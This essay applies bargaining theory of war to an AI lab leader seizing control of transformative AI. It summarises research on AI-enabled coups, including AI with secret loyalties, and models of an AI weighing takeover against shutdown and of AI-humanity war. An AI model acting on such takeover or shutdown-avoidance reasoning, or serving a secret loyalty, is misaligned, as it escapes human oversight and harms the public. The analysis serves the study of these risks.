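# The bargaining theory of war applied to seizing control of transformative AI

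## What would it mean to seize control of transformative AI, and what is the alternative?

The bargaining theory of war in political science treats war as a failed negotiation. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so the two sides end up with less between them than they had at the start. They could instead have agreed on roughly the division the war was likely to produce and kept what the fighting destroyed. The theory is an attempt to explain why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

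Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces the approach back at least to 1960, when the economist Thomas Schelling observed that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon considered three obstacles that could keep even rational leaders from settling. One side may know something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and have reason to bluff about it. One side may stand to gain later by breaking the deal, with nobody to enforce it. Or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, though Fearon found this obstacle less convincing, and Powell later argued that it is also a problem of trusting the other side to keep a deal. Fearon set aside two simpler explanations, that leaders are irrational and that they order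 wars whose burdens fall on other people, though either could be true of a particular leader.

Both men wrote about states, but their reasoning applies to any two parties who can settle or fight. One such pair is the head of a company that builds very powerful AI and the people who could stop that person from using it to take power. Most work applying the theory to AI is about other pairs. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence, and other work concerns conflict between AI systems and humanity. The theory's implications for a company leader are therefore largely inferred from the model.

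### The prize and the parties

"Transformative AI" is a term from Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it means AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added more concrete ones. An AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if, at about the cost of hiring people, it could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or the work that earned more than half the world's wages. So would surveillance, weaponry or some other AI-centred technology powerful enough to drive the transition by itself. None of these requires a humanlike mind, or even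 skill at everything. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous.

Transformative AI here means AI capable enough to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The effect on power is what matters for a theory of bargaining, and control over the AI is what the parties would bargain or fight over.

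The lab leader, L, is the person or small group in command of a company that builds the most capable AI. The other side, S, is everyone with the power to resist a seizure: above all the state, with its army, police and courts, but also the company's board and staff, rival companies and foreign governments. Treating S as one party is a simplification, because a legislature and an army can want different things, and a leader might buy off one of them to use against the other. Fearon likewise treats each state as if it had a single mind, and so concedes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. The simplification is useful here because the logic is easiest to see with two parties.

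### What counts as a seizure

A seizure is an attempt to take lasting control by force, fraud or unlawful use of AI, without the other side's consent. Growing rich by selling a better product does not count, and neither does lawful lobbying, however much power it brings. Selling a government an AI system that the seller secretly controls would count if the seller meant it as a way to take power, because the government did not consent to that control.

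The closest familiar comparison is a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, distinguishes two main kinds. In a military coup, people inside the armed forces take over abruptly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela, and there may be no clear moment when the old legal order ended. A company leader starts with neither an army nor a public office. But the moment a company leader seized control would probably also be hard to identify, since much of the run-up could look like ordinary business.

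Writers on AI and power often use the term "decisive strategic advantage". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much superiority that takes depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take more than the ability to destroy, because the winner has to be safe from later attacks.

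A leader can attempt a seizure without such a lead, with a chance of success (p) well short of certainty. A party can also hold a very large lead and not use it, as the United States did while it was the only nuclear power, between 1945 and 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes two ways Washington might have turned that monopoly into lasting control. It could have threatened a first strike against Soviet nuclear development, and carried it out if necessary, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann at times urged. Or it could have given up the monopoly in return for a world authority over nuclear weapons. It tried a version of this bargain with the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put an international agency in charge of the technology and denied the great powers a veto over penalties for violations.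 Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The American lead may never have been decisive, but a lab leader would face the same choice between using a lead and trading it away.

### Why AI could make supporters unnecessary

Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed the help of many other people. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Davidson on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that a dictator cannot personally collect the taxes or hold all the guns, and the people who do can refuse or switch to somebody who treats them better. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because discontent had spread through so many parts of society that the country no longer functioned.

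In April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report, that this dependence could end. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as strategy, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons development. If AI can also do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a would-be ruler no longer needs their cooperation, and their refusal is no longer a check. The researchers conclude that a very small group, or one person, could then take over even an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this, and they name three things that would raise the risk.

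The first is AI that is loyal to the leaders of institutions. An AI workforce built to obey the person at the top would not refuse unlawful orders, as people in armies and ministries sometimes do. Davidson and colleagues do not expect such obedience by default, because they foresee pressure to make AI follow the law. But they worry that leaders will push for obedience instead, that it is hard to specify what an AI should do when the law and its instructions seem to conflict, and that nobody will look closely during a war or an emergency.

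The second is secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its institution but actually advances one person's interests, as a human spy would. The report treats executives of leading AI companies as the most probable source because they have great power over how the systems are made, and once AI does most of the research, few employees would be in a position to notice anything wrong. Davidson said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the AI of the time was not capable enough to do this, and that extensive testing would probably expose it. He was concerned about later systems.

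The third is exclusive access. If everyone had equally capable AI, groups could keep one another in check. But few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, and the first to automate its own research may pull far ahead of the rest. Only a handful of executives at that company may have access to its strongest systems, and they could conceal how capable those systems are.

Each of these affects quantities in the bargaining model. Exclusive access raises p. Loyal AI lowers the cost of an attempt, since the leader needs to recruit fewer people and fewer might inform on the plot. It also makes winning more valuable to the leader personally, because human supporters expect a share of the spoils and AI systems built to obey presumably would not.

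The report is mainly about the means of seizing power. Its scenarios are illustrations, with no probabilities attached, and it says less about when a person who could seize power would choose to. It does suggest that many people might be opportunists, who would act only if a clear opportunity came to them. In one invented scenario, a company grows to enormous size, the government tries to break it up, and the chief executive responds by overthrowing the government. The two sides never negotiate, although the chief executive could have offered to give up part of the business or accept supervision, and the government could have offered to leave the rest alone.

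### A share by agreement

The alternative to seizing control is a share that the other side agrees to. That share could be wealth, such as a protected stake in the company's profits. It could also be a public office, votes on whatever body governs the technology, or a say over how the AI is used, such as a right to veto certain uses. A leader who stays within the law already has some of these things, so choosing peace would still leave them with something.

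Forethought recommends several arrangements of this kind, though to protect against coups rather than to reward anyone for refraining from one. They include strong, independent company boards, rules that require companies to seek approval before dangerous developments, and agreements between countries modeled on the wartime Quebec Agreement on atomic research. Davidson and colleagues think contracts between companies and governments are especially promising, because they are relatively easy to put in place and could let either party veto a dangerous project. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agreements to share power after the arrival of AI with general, human-level abilities are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up dramatically.

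The model represents all of this as one number, the fraction of the whole prize that goes to the leader. This is crude, since a veto and a billion dollars are different goods, but it makes a deal and a fight comparable.

### Why a good gamble does not explain a seizure

Seizing control is a gamble, while an agreed share is certain if the deal holds. We can compare them by expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500. A risk-neutral person considers only this average, so they would trade the toss for any sure sum above $500.

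Many people would take less, which makes them risk-averse. Economists represent this by assuming that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. For example, if a person values money by its square root, the toss is worth 0.5 × √1,000, or about 15.8, to them. A sure $250 has the same value, so they would accept any sure sum above that. Someone who turned down a sure $500 to toss the coin would be risk-acceptant.

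Risk aversion favours settling, since the leader could lose everything in a failed seizure. Dialogue Review gives Bostrom's example that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. Fearon assumes that state leaders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, with Hitler as a possible exception, and likens risk-acceptant leaders to compulsive gamblers. It is much less clear whether the founders of AI companies resemble heads of state in this respect.

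Suppose that full control of transformative AI is worth 100 to each side and that the leader, who is risk-neutral, currently holds a share worth 30. An attempt to seize control would have a 60% chance of success and would bring nothing if it failed. Either way, the attempt would reduce the value of the outcome to the leader by 10. Its expected value is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, which is more than the leader's current 30, so it may seem that the leader will seize control.

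Fearon calls this perhaps the most common informal explanation of war among those that assume rational leaders, but he rejects it. The other side has a 40% chance of keeping everything, and if it also loses 10 by resisting, it can expect 30 from a fight. An agreement that gives the leader 55 and leaves the other side 45 is better for both of them. It is one of many such agreements, which together make up the bargaining range. The figure of 50 is how much the leader can hold out for. A stronger leader could hold out for more, but would still do better with an agreement than with a fight.

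Paying someone not to overthrow the government looks much like extortion, and a state might be wrong to do it even if both sides would be better off. But as long as an agreement that would benefit both sides exists, the leader's good odds cannot by themselves explain a seizure. Something must also have kept the two sides from finding that agreement or relying on it.

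## Why should a costly fight lose to a negotiated split?

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can refuse and start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each person, so someone who is risk-neutral would turn down any offer below that. Together they can expect only $60 from fighting, because the fight uses up $40 of the $100 they could have divided. Any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight would.

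### The bargaining range

The general version replaces the $100 with a prize of size 1. Let x be the share that goes to the lab leader, so that the other side gets 1 − x. If they fight, the leader wins the whole prize with probability p, and the other side wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also costs the leader c_L on average and the other side c_S. Fearon calls this a costly lottery. The leader's expected value from a fight is

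p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_L = p − c_L.

This is the leader's reservation level, and the leader does better by accepting any share above it than by fighting. By the same arithmetic, the other side expects 1 − p − c_S from a fight. It prefers a deal when 1 − x > 1 − p − c_S, which means the leader's share x must be less than p + c_S.

Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a fight whenever the leader's share lies in the bargaining range, between p − c_L and p + c_S. The width of this range is (p + c_S) − (p − c_L) = c_L + c_S, the total cost of fighting. The leader's chance of winning, p, cancels out, so a higher p moves the range upwards without narrowing it, unless the range reaches the limit at 0 or 1.

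For illustration, suppose a lab leader has a 30% chance of seizing control (p = 0.3), an attempt would cost the leader a tenth of the prize (c_L = 0.1), and resisting it would cost the other side a fifth (c_S = 0.2). The leader can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from an attempt, and the other side can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. These add up to 0.7, so the attempt would waste 0.3 of the prize. Any agreement that gives the leader between 0.2 and 0.5 of the prize, and the other side the rest, is better for both than a fight.

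A real attempt might leave the leader in control of only some of the AI. The model allows for this. In *Applications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the theory, p can stand for either the chance of getting everything or the proportion a side can expect to get. Both readings give the same expected value.

Fearon's proof that a range always exists also covers people who are risk-averse. A deal that gives the leader a share equal to p shows the core of the argument. A risk-neutral leader values that share at p, and a risk-averse leader values it at p or more, because a risk-averse person values a sure share at least as much as a gamble with the same average. Both values are higher than p − c_L as long as c_L is positive. The other side receives 1 − p, which is better than 1 − p − c_S for the same reason. Since both sides gain from this deal, they would also gain if the leader's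 share were slightly larger or smaller.

Risk aversion widens the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. If both sides value a share by its square root, as in the earlier coin-toss example, the leader would accept as little as 0.04 instead of fighting, since √0.04 = 0.2. The other side would need at least 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5, so the leader's share could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.75. Even if fighting had no cost, the range would run from 0.09 to 0.51.

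None of this determines which deal within the range the two sides will reach. In one version of Fearon's model, one side changes the division and the other must accept it or fight. A leader who could do this and knew the other side's costs would take 0.5, the most the other side would tolerate. If the other side could make a single final offer, it would offer the leader 0.2. The order of moves can therefore matter more to the leader than a large change in the odds, although neither version ends in a fight when both sides know all the numbers.

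### Who has a reason to threaten a fight

So far the two sides have been dividing a prize that nobody holds, but in practice a lab leader already has something, such as shares in the company and influence over how its AI is used. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) compares what a side already has with what it could expect from fighting. A side is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep its current share, and satisfied otherwise.

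A leader whose current share is q is dissatisfied only if p − c_L is greater than q, which in the example means a share below 0.2. A leader who already holds 0.25 would expect to end up worse off by attempting a seizure, even with a 30% chance of winning everything. Such a leader could still threaten a seizure in the hope of getting more, but if the other side knew these numbers, it would have no reason to believe the threat.

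The state and its allies can be dissatisfied too. If the leader holds more than 0.5, they could expect to gain by taking some of it back by force, for instance by occupying the company's data centres. If the leader's share is between 0.2 and 0.5, neither side can expect to gain by fighting. Both sides cannot be dissatisfied at once, because the leader's share would have to be below p − c_L and also above p + c_S, which is impossible if fighting is costly.

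Suppose the leader holds only 0.1 and is therefore dissatisfied. The other side could refuse to give more and fight, for an expected 0.5, or raise the leader's share to 0.2 and keep 0.8. Conceding is better by 0.3, which again is the total cost of the fight. This gain is the same however much the other side has to concede. It has to concede more only when the leader is more likely to win, and then it would also get less from fighting.

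Powell's 2006 article describes a historical problem with this result. If it were a complete explanation, Britain should have given Hitler enough to avoid war once it understood what he wanted. Instead, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concludes that a lack of information cannot be the basic cause of such wars and that there must be another cause, such as an inability to rely on promises.

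In an earlier article, Powell tried to settle a long argument among political scientists about whether peace is safer when power is evenly spread or when one side is much stronger. In his model, neither answer is right in general, because the chance of war depends on how far the division of benefits differs from the division of power. If the two roughly match, nobody can gain enough from fighting to cover the cost, and the chance of war is zero. If they do not, and each side is unsure how costly the other would find a war, the chance of war generally rises as the gap grows.

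A high p therefore does not by itself make a lab leader dangerous, because a very powerful leader with a correspondingly large share could be satisfied. A weaker leader with almost nothing might not be. A leader can also become dissatisfied without losing anything. If better AI raised p from 0.3 to 0.6 and costs stayed the same, the leader's reservation level would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A leader who had been content with a share of 0.25 would now expect to gain from a seizure, and the other side would have to offer more to prevent one.

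### Conscience and prison

The cost c_L covers more than money and damage. Fearon measures costs relative to what a side stands to gain, so two states with little to win from each other would have large costs even if a war did hardly any harm. Powell reads the cost more broadly, as a measure of how unwilling a side is to use force. On that reading, c_L includes a leader's moral reluctance, because it makes a seizure less attractive to that leader even if the plan would work.

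Fear of prison also belongs there. South Korea's former president Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly revoked it within hours. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026. In December an appeals court gave him 23 years in a separate case, over drones he was accused of sending to Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law. The same court gave his former defence minister 23 years and a former military counterintelligence chief 10. The Supreme Court had already upheld a seven-year sentence against him in another case, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

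These two costs behave differently when the odds change. A leader with scruples pays for them whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Prison follows mainly from failure, because a leader who wins lasting control also controls the courts. We can write this as

c_L = m + (1 − p) × k,

where m is the leader's moral reluctance and k is how bad prison would be, both measured as shares of the prize. If m = 0.03, k = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the total is 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.1, the figure used above. If p doubles to 0.6, the expected cost of prison falls from 0.07 to 0.04 and the leader's reservation level rises to 0.53. Better odds therefore make a seizure more tempting in two ways. They raise the chance of winning the prize, and they lower the chance of punishment.

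With enough reluctance, the leader is no longer tempted to seize control. If m were 0.3, c_L would be 0.37, which is more than p, so the leader would expect to end up worse off by attempting a seizure even if they currently had nothing. Enough dread of prison would also remove the temptation for a leader with very few scruples. At k = 0.5, the risk of prison alone adds 0.35 to c_L, which is also more than p.

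Scruples lower the share that a leader can credibly hold out for, so a conscientious leader may end up with less than a ruthless one, who has no reason to hide being ruthless. But a leader convinced that everyone else would misuse the AI might regard seizing it as a duty, which would make m negative. If that feeling outweighed every other cost on both sides, no bargaining range would be left. Fearon excludes this possibility by assuming that fighting costs each side something overall and that neither enjoys it for its own sake.

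### Explanations that leave out the deal

Several familiar accounts of war explain why a side might be able or tempted to fight. Fearon objects that they do not explain why the two sides fail to find a split that both would prefer to fighting.

One explanation for war is anarchy, the lack of any authority above states that can enforce rules. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon agrees that world politics differs in this important way from life inside a country, where the government can punish people who use violence. But even when nobody would punish them, both sides still lose something by fighting. Suppose the lab leader in the example had no court to fear, so that c_L fell to 0.03. The bargaining range would shrink, but it would still run from 0.27 to 0.5. If anarchy matters, it must be because it stops the sides from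 reaching or keeping such a deal, and an explanation has to show how.

A second explanation for war is that fighting has a positive expected value. The earlier example of a leader with a 60% chance of success showed why one side's good odds are not enough to explain a fight. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a version in which both sides expect more from war than from peace. But two sides that agree on the odds and do not enjoy risk cannot both expect more from war than from the same division.

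The third account, rising power, is that a side that expects to grow weaker may want to fight while it still has a good chance. A lab leader whose lead over rival companies was shrinking might reason the same way. Fearon asks why the rising side, which has every reason to avoid being attacked while it is weak, would not offer concessions, now and in the future, that make an early attack unattractive. He also asks why the declining side should expect an attack later, when fighting will still be costly and both sides will still prefer some deals to it. A change in the balance of power is therefore not enough to explain a fight. There must also be some reason why the declining side cannot count on the concessions continuing.

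### Why miscalculation needs a further cause

Miscalculation looks like a better explanation because it can remove the perceived bargaining range. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $100 − $20 = $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much.

The same thing can happen with less extreme beliefs. Suppose the lab leader thinks a seizure has a 70% chance of success and the other side thinks it has a 30% chance. With the same costs as before, the leader holds out for 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while the other side will concede no more than 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In general, the range disappears when the leader's estimate exceeds the other side's by more than c_L + c_S, here 0.3. Smaller disagreements narrow the range but leave some deals available.

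Fearon asks how two rational sides could disagree so much. One possibility is that emotion biases them, as when leaders believe their own propaganda about their soldiers' courage. Another is that the world is complicated, and analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. Fearon finds both plausible but counts neither as fully rational. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should hold the same beliefs. That leaves the possibility that each side knows something the other does not.

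Ignorance can explain a war only if something also stops the two sides from telling each other the truth or from being believed. A rational leader who knows that the other side has secrets should realise that their own estimate may be wrong. If the two sides pooled what they knew, they would arrive at a common estimate and see deals that both preferred to fighting. The same is true when one side misjudges how willing the other is to fight. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The obstacle usually proposed is that each side could get a better deal by bluffing.

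Fearon's strict standard of rationality may exclude an important source of disagreement in the case of AI. Nobody has ever fought over transformative AI, so there are no past attempts from which to estimate p. A company and a government could share the same test results and still reach very different conclusions about what the AI would achieve against an army or a power grid.

### What the argument takes for granted

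Fearon lists three assumptions behind the bargaining range. The first is that a given side has one true probability of winning, and that both sides know such a probability exists even if their estimates of it differ. They should then realise that some deals are acceptable to both, although they may not know which ones.

He also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Suppose instead that both sides value a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. With the same odds and costs as before, the leader would need a share of about 0.45 to give up the fight, since 0.45² is roughly 0.2. The other side would need about 0.71, since 0.71² is roughly 0.5. Those shares add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both sides.

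Powell later showed that even two risk-seeking sides can do better than fighting. They could hold a lottery that gives the whole prize to the leader with probability 0.3 and to the other side with probability 0.7. The lottery has the same odds as the fight but none of the costs, so it is worth 0.3 to the leader and 0.7 to the other side, instead of 0.2 and 0.5. But the loser of the lottery might refuse to hand over the prize and fight anyway.

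The third assumption is that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. If only a few divisions are possible, all of them may fall outside the range.

Most versions of the model also assume that fighting is costly but keeping the peace is free. Powell points out that a state may have to pay for its defence year after year. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose that guarding against a seizure for as long as the leader remained a threat would use up a share g of the prize for the other side. The most it would concede then falls from p + c_S to p + c_S − g, and the bargaining range closes once g exceeds c_L + c_S. In the lab-leader example, permanent monitoring and defence would have to use up more than 0.3 of the prize to close the range. Powell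 treats this as a problem of trust, since guarding would be unnecessary if the leader could make a binding promise not to attack.

Fearon's three obstacles to a deal (private information, commitment problems and an indivisible prize) may not be the only ones. Slantchev has shown that costly fighting is possible even when both sides know everything and peace is available. Each side can hurt the other, and each keeps fighting because stopping would leave it with one of its worst possible settlements. Powell considers such models a weak explanation because they also have peaceful outcomes that are better for both sides. Without a good theory of why the sides would end up in a violent outcome instead, the fighting remains unexplained.

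## What changes when one side is a company leader and the prize is the long-term future?

### From states to AI systems

Fearon and Powell were thinking about states, but other researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI systems that might fight humanity. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers systems that want different things from people, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. He asks why the two sides might fail to reach a deal.

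One reason the two sides might fight is that they may disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, no war of this kind has happened, and biological weapons might not harm a computer. This uncertainty would not matter if both sides estimated the same odds, but Goldstein expects that they might not, because AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who think of AI as just a tool may also feel certain of winning and see nobody to negotiate with.

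Goldstein also expects AI to keep growing more powerful, so people could not count on it to honor a bargain it accepted while it was weaker.

A war might also be hard to limit once it had begun. Enemies often limit their wars by using what Thomas Schelling called focal points, choices so conspicuous that people settle on them without discussion. For example, people who win a prize if they all name the same positive number tend to say 1. In war, a focal point can be a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Such limits usually depend on both sides having something similar to lose, so that each spares the other's cities to protect its own. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory, so Goldstein fears that a war against them would become total even if both sides wanted to limit it.

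All of this assumes that the two sides could consider a deal. Leaving deals out can make a takeover look unavoidable. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives an AI only two options, to obey or to take over, and assumes that a takeover would succeed. Suppose the AI gains 1 unit each period, values each period's gain 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance each period that people will shut it down. Obeying is worth about 50 units to it. Taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover, so it will take over if it would lose less than about 49. But if people could guarantee never to shut it down, obeying would be worth 100 and the AI would have no reason to take over.

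Such a guarantee is hard to make believable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the present relationship between people and advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back if the other holds back, and 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back if the other attacks. A treaty would not help, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court in which to sue.

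They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and go to court, so that both sides can profit from many small trades. Courts can enforce a contract to exchange computing power for a vaccine, though not a promise not to destroy humanity. If each trade earns each side 3, 1,667 trades earn each side 5,001, which is more than a successful surprise attack would earn. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

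The calculation also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein give future trades the same weight as present ones, and suggest that discounting future trades would generally just require more of them. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would remain more attractive. The discount per trade might be small enough if the parties traded thousands of times a day, but not if they made a few large deals a year.

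### A challenger who already has rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because it has nothing to lose. The leader of an AI company, by contrast, already has the legal rights that they want to give to AI, along with a fortune, a reputation and personal freedom that the state can threaten to take away.

They also point out that company leaders, unlike states, live under a government rather than in anarchy. Besides fighting or making concessions, a government that suspects a plot can inspect the company, question its staff or arrest the leader, and any of these may do far less harm than a war. But these options work only while the state is the stronger party, so a leader's promise not to seize power has the same weakness as a treaty between AI and humanity.

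Some of Goldstein's other concerns are milder when the challenger is human. The leader and the officials on the other side probably reason in similar ways and understand each other's fears. They also share a legal system, which provides conspicuous lines not to cross, such as openly defying a court order. But both sides would be uncertain about what the company's AI could do, and a seizure that took only a few hours might leave no time to limit the conflict.

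Trade could give a leader another reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. It is less clear whether a leader with very capable AI would still gain much from trading with other people. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave some work to them, because it could spend its own time on something more valuable. They concede that this reason would disappear if people used energy that the AI needed more, or if they could no longer do anything that saved it valuable time.

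Goldstein deliberately leaves out the motives of individual leaders, on the grounds that nobody can say much about what will motivate future leaders. That is reasonable when the parties are all of humanity and a population of AI systems, but less so when one party is a single person, whose attitude to risk and desire for power can change the smallest share they would accept.

### When the prize grows

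Control of transformative AI could be worth far more than any company or country is today, especially if it came with control over the resources of space. Whether a larger prize makes a deal harder to reach depends on how the losses from fighting grow with the size of the prize.

Suppose the two people in Fearon's example had $100,000 to divide instead of $100, and a fight still cost each of them $20. Each could expect 0.5 × $100,000 − $20 = $49,980 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave the first person between $49,980 and $50,020. The bargaining range is still $40 wide, but it shrinks from 40% of the prize to 0.04%. Very small mistakes could then prevent a deal, because no split would satisfy both people if the first person's estimate of their own chance of winning were more than 0.04 percentage points higher than the second person's estimate of it.

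For a lab leader, prison is largely a fixed loss of this kind. In the earlier example, the prospect of prison was as bad for the leader as losing a tenth of the prize. If the prize became a thousand times more valuable to the leader while prison stayed as unpleasant, the prospect of prison would be only as bad as losing one ten-thousandth of the prize. The same punishment would then deter the leader much less.

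But some costs grow with the prize. Goldstein uses a version of the model in which fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. The leader then expects p(1 − d) from a fight, and the other side expects (1 − p)(1 − d). The other side prefers any deal that leaves it more than this, so the leader's share can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range therefore runs from

p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d,

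and its width is always d. With even odds and d = 0.2, each side expects 40% of the prize from a fight, and they can bargain over the remaining 20%. That would be $20,000 if the prize were $100,000, and it would still be a fifth if the prize were a galaxy.

A fight over AI might destroy data centres and chip factories, but people could eventually rebuild those. The loss would last longer if the AI escaped its user's control. A leader preparing a seizure might remove safeguards, rush the training of a new system or hide the system's behaviour from the employees best able to notice a problem. If the system then stopped obeying anyone, neither the leader nor the state would get the prize. If this happened in one seizure attempt out of ten and never under a peaceful agreement, d would be at least 0.1, however large the prize.

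Peaceful development might also end with the AI out of control, so d depends on how much a seizure adds to that risk. If the chance of losing control were 15% with a seizure and 5% without one, the average share of the prize that survived would fall from 0.95 to 0.85. That is a loss of about 11%, so d would be about 0.11.

A leader could also believe the opposite, that competing companies or a careless government would be more likely than the leader alone to lose control of the AI. A seizure would then seem to the leader to protect the prize, and the bargaining range could narrow or disappear. The other side might be able to restore it by offering stricter safety rules or a veto over dangerous projects, along with a share of the wealth.

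### How much a sure share is worth

A larger prize tempts some people more than others. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example about the United States and China that, according to its author, could also apply to companies and individuals. Each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

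The example assumes that both countries have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase in resources equally. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A sure 100 units are also worth 2. Each country would therefore prefer any sure amount above 100 units to the gamble, and the proposed deal offers fifty times that.

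A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone considers as good as the gamble. If the chance of winning is p, the gamble in this example is worth 4p, and its certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 4p. At p = 0.9 this is about 3,980 units, so a side that was very likely to win everything would still give up more than half of it to avoid a 10% chance of ending up with almost nothing.

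A leader with linear utility values the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first, and so is risk-neutral. With a 90% chance of winning, that leader would reject any deal worth less than about 9,000 units. The following table compares the two kinds of leader, assuming the other side has logarithmic utility.

| Leader's chance of winning | Logarithmic leader needs | Linear leader needs | Other side needs |
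|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100 | about 5,000 | 100 |
| 90% | about 3,980 | about 9,000 | about 2.5 |
| 99% | about 9,120 | about 9,900 | about 1.1 |

In every row, the two sides together need less than 10,000 units, so they could still reach a deal. As in the earlier square-root example, risk aversion creates a bargaining range even without any cost of fighting, and here only one side has to be risk-averse.

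It is hard to know which description better fits a real lab leader. Someone who wanted resources for personal comfort would soon have enough, while someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or with monuments, could always use more. Forethought likewise notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more linearly. An idealistic leader could therefore be harder to buy off than a greedy one, but might also object more strongly to violence.

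The logarithmic result depends heavily on what the loser keeps. If losing left someone with 1,000 units instead of 1, an even gamble would be worth about 3,160 guaranteed units instead of 100. A leader who expected to retire comfortably abroad after a failed seizure would therefore have less reason to settle than one who expected to lose everything.

Logarithmic utility also means that the threat of prison loses less of its force as the prize grows. If the prize grew from 10,000 units to 10 million, its value on a base-10 logarithmic scale would rise only from 4 to 7. Suppose prison would be as bad for the leader as a tenfold loss of resources, which is worth 1 on the same scale. The harm of prison would then fall from a quarter of the prize's value to a seventh, whereas with linear utility it would shrink a thousandfold relative to the prize. Threats of punishment may therefore still deter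 a self-interested leader when they no longer deter one with limitless ambitions.

People with different attitudes to risk can also make deals that depend on how large the prize turns out to be. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who has linear utility, and Bob, who has logarithmic utility. There is an equal chance that both will receive 100 units or both will receive 10. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if they receive 100 each, and Annie will give Bob 8 if they receive 10 each. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 to 66, and makes Bob's prospects as good to him as a certain 35.5 units, up from 31.6. A state could satisfy an ambitious leader in the same way, by offering a small share if AI proved modestly useful and a much larger one if it opened up space.

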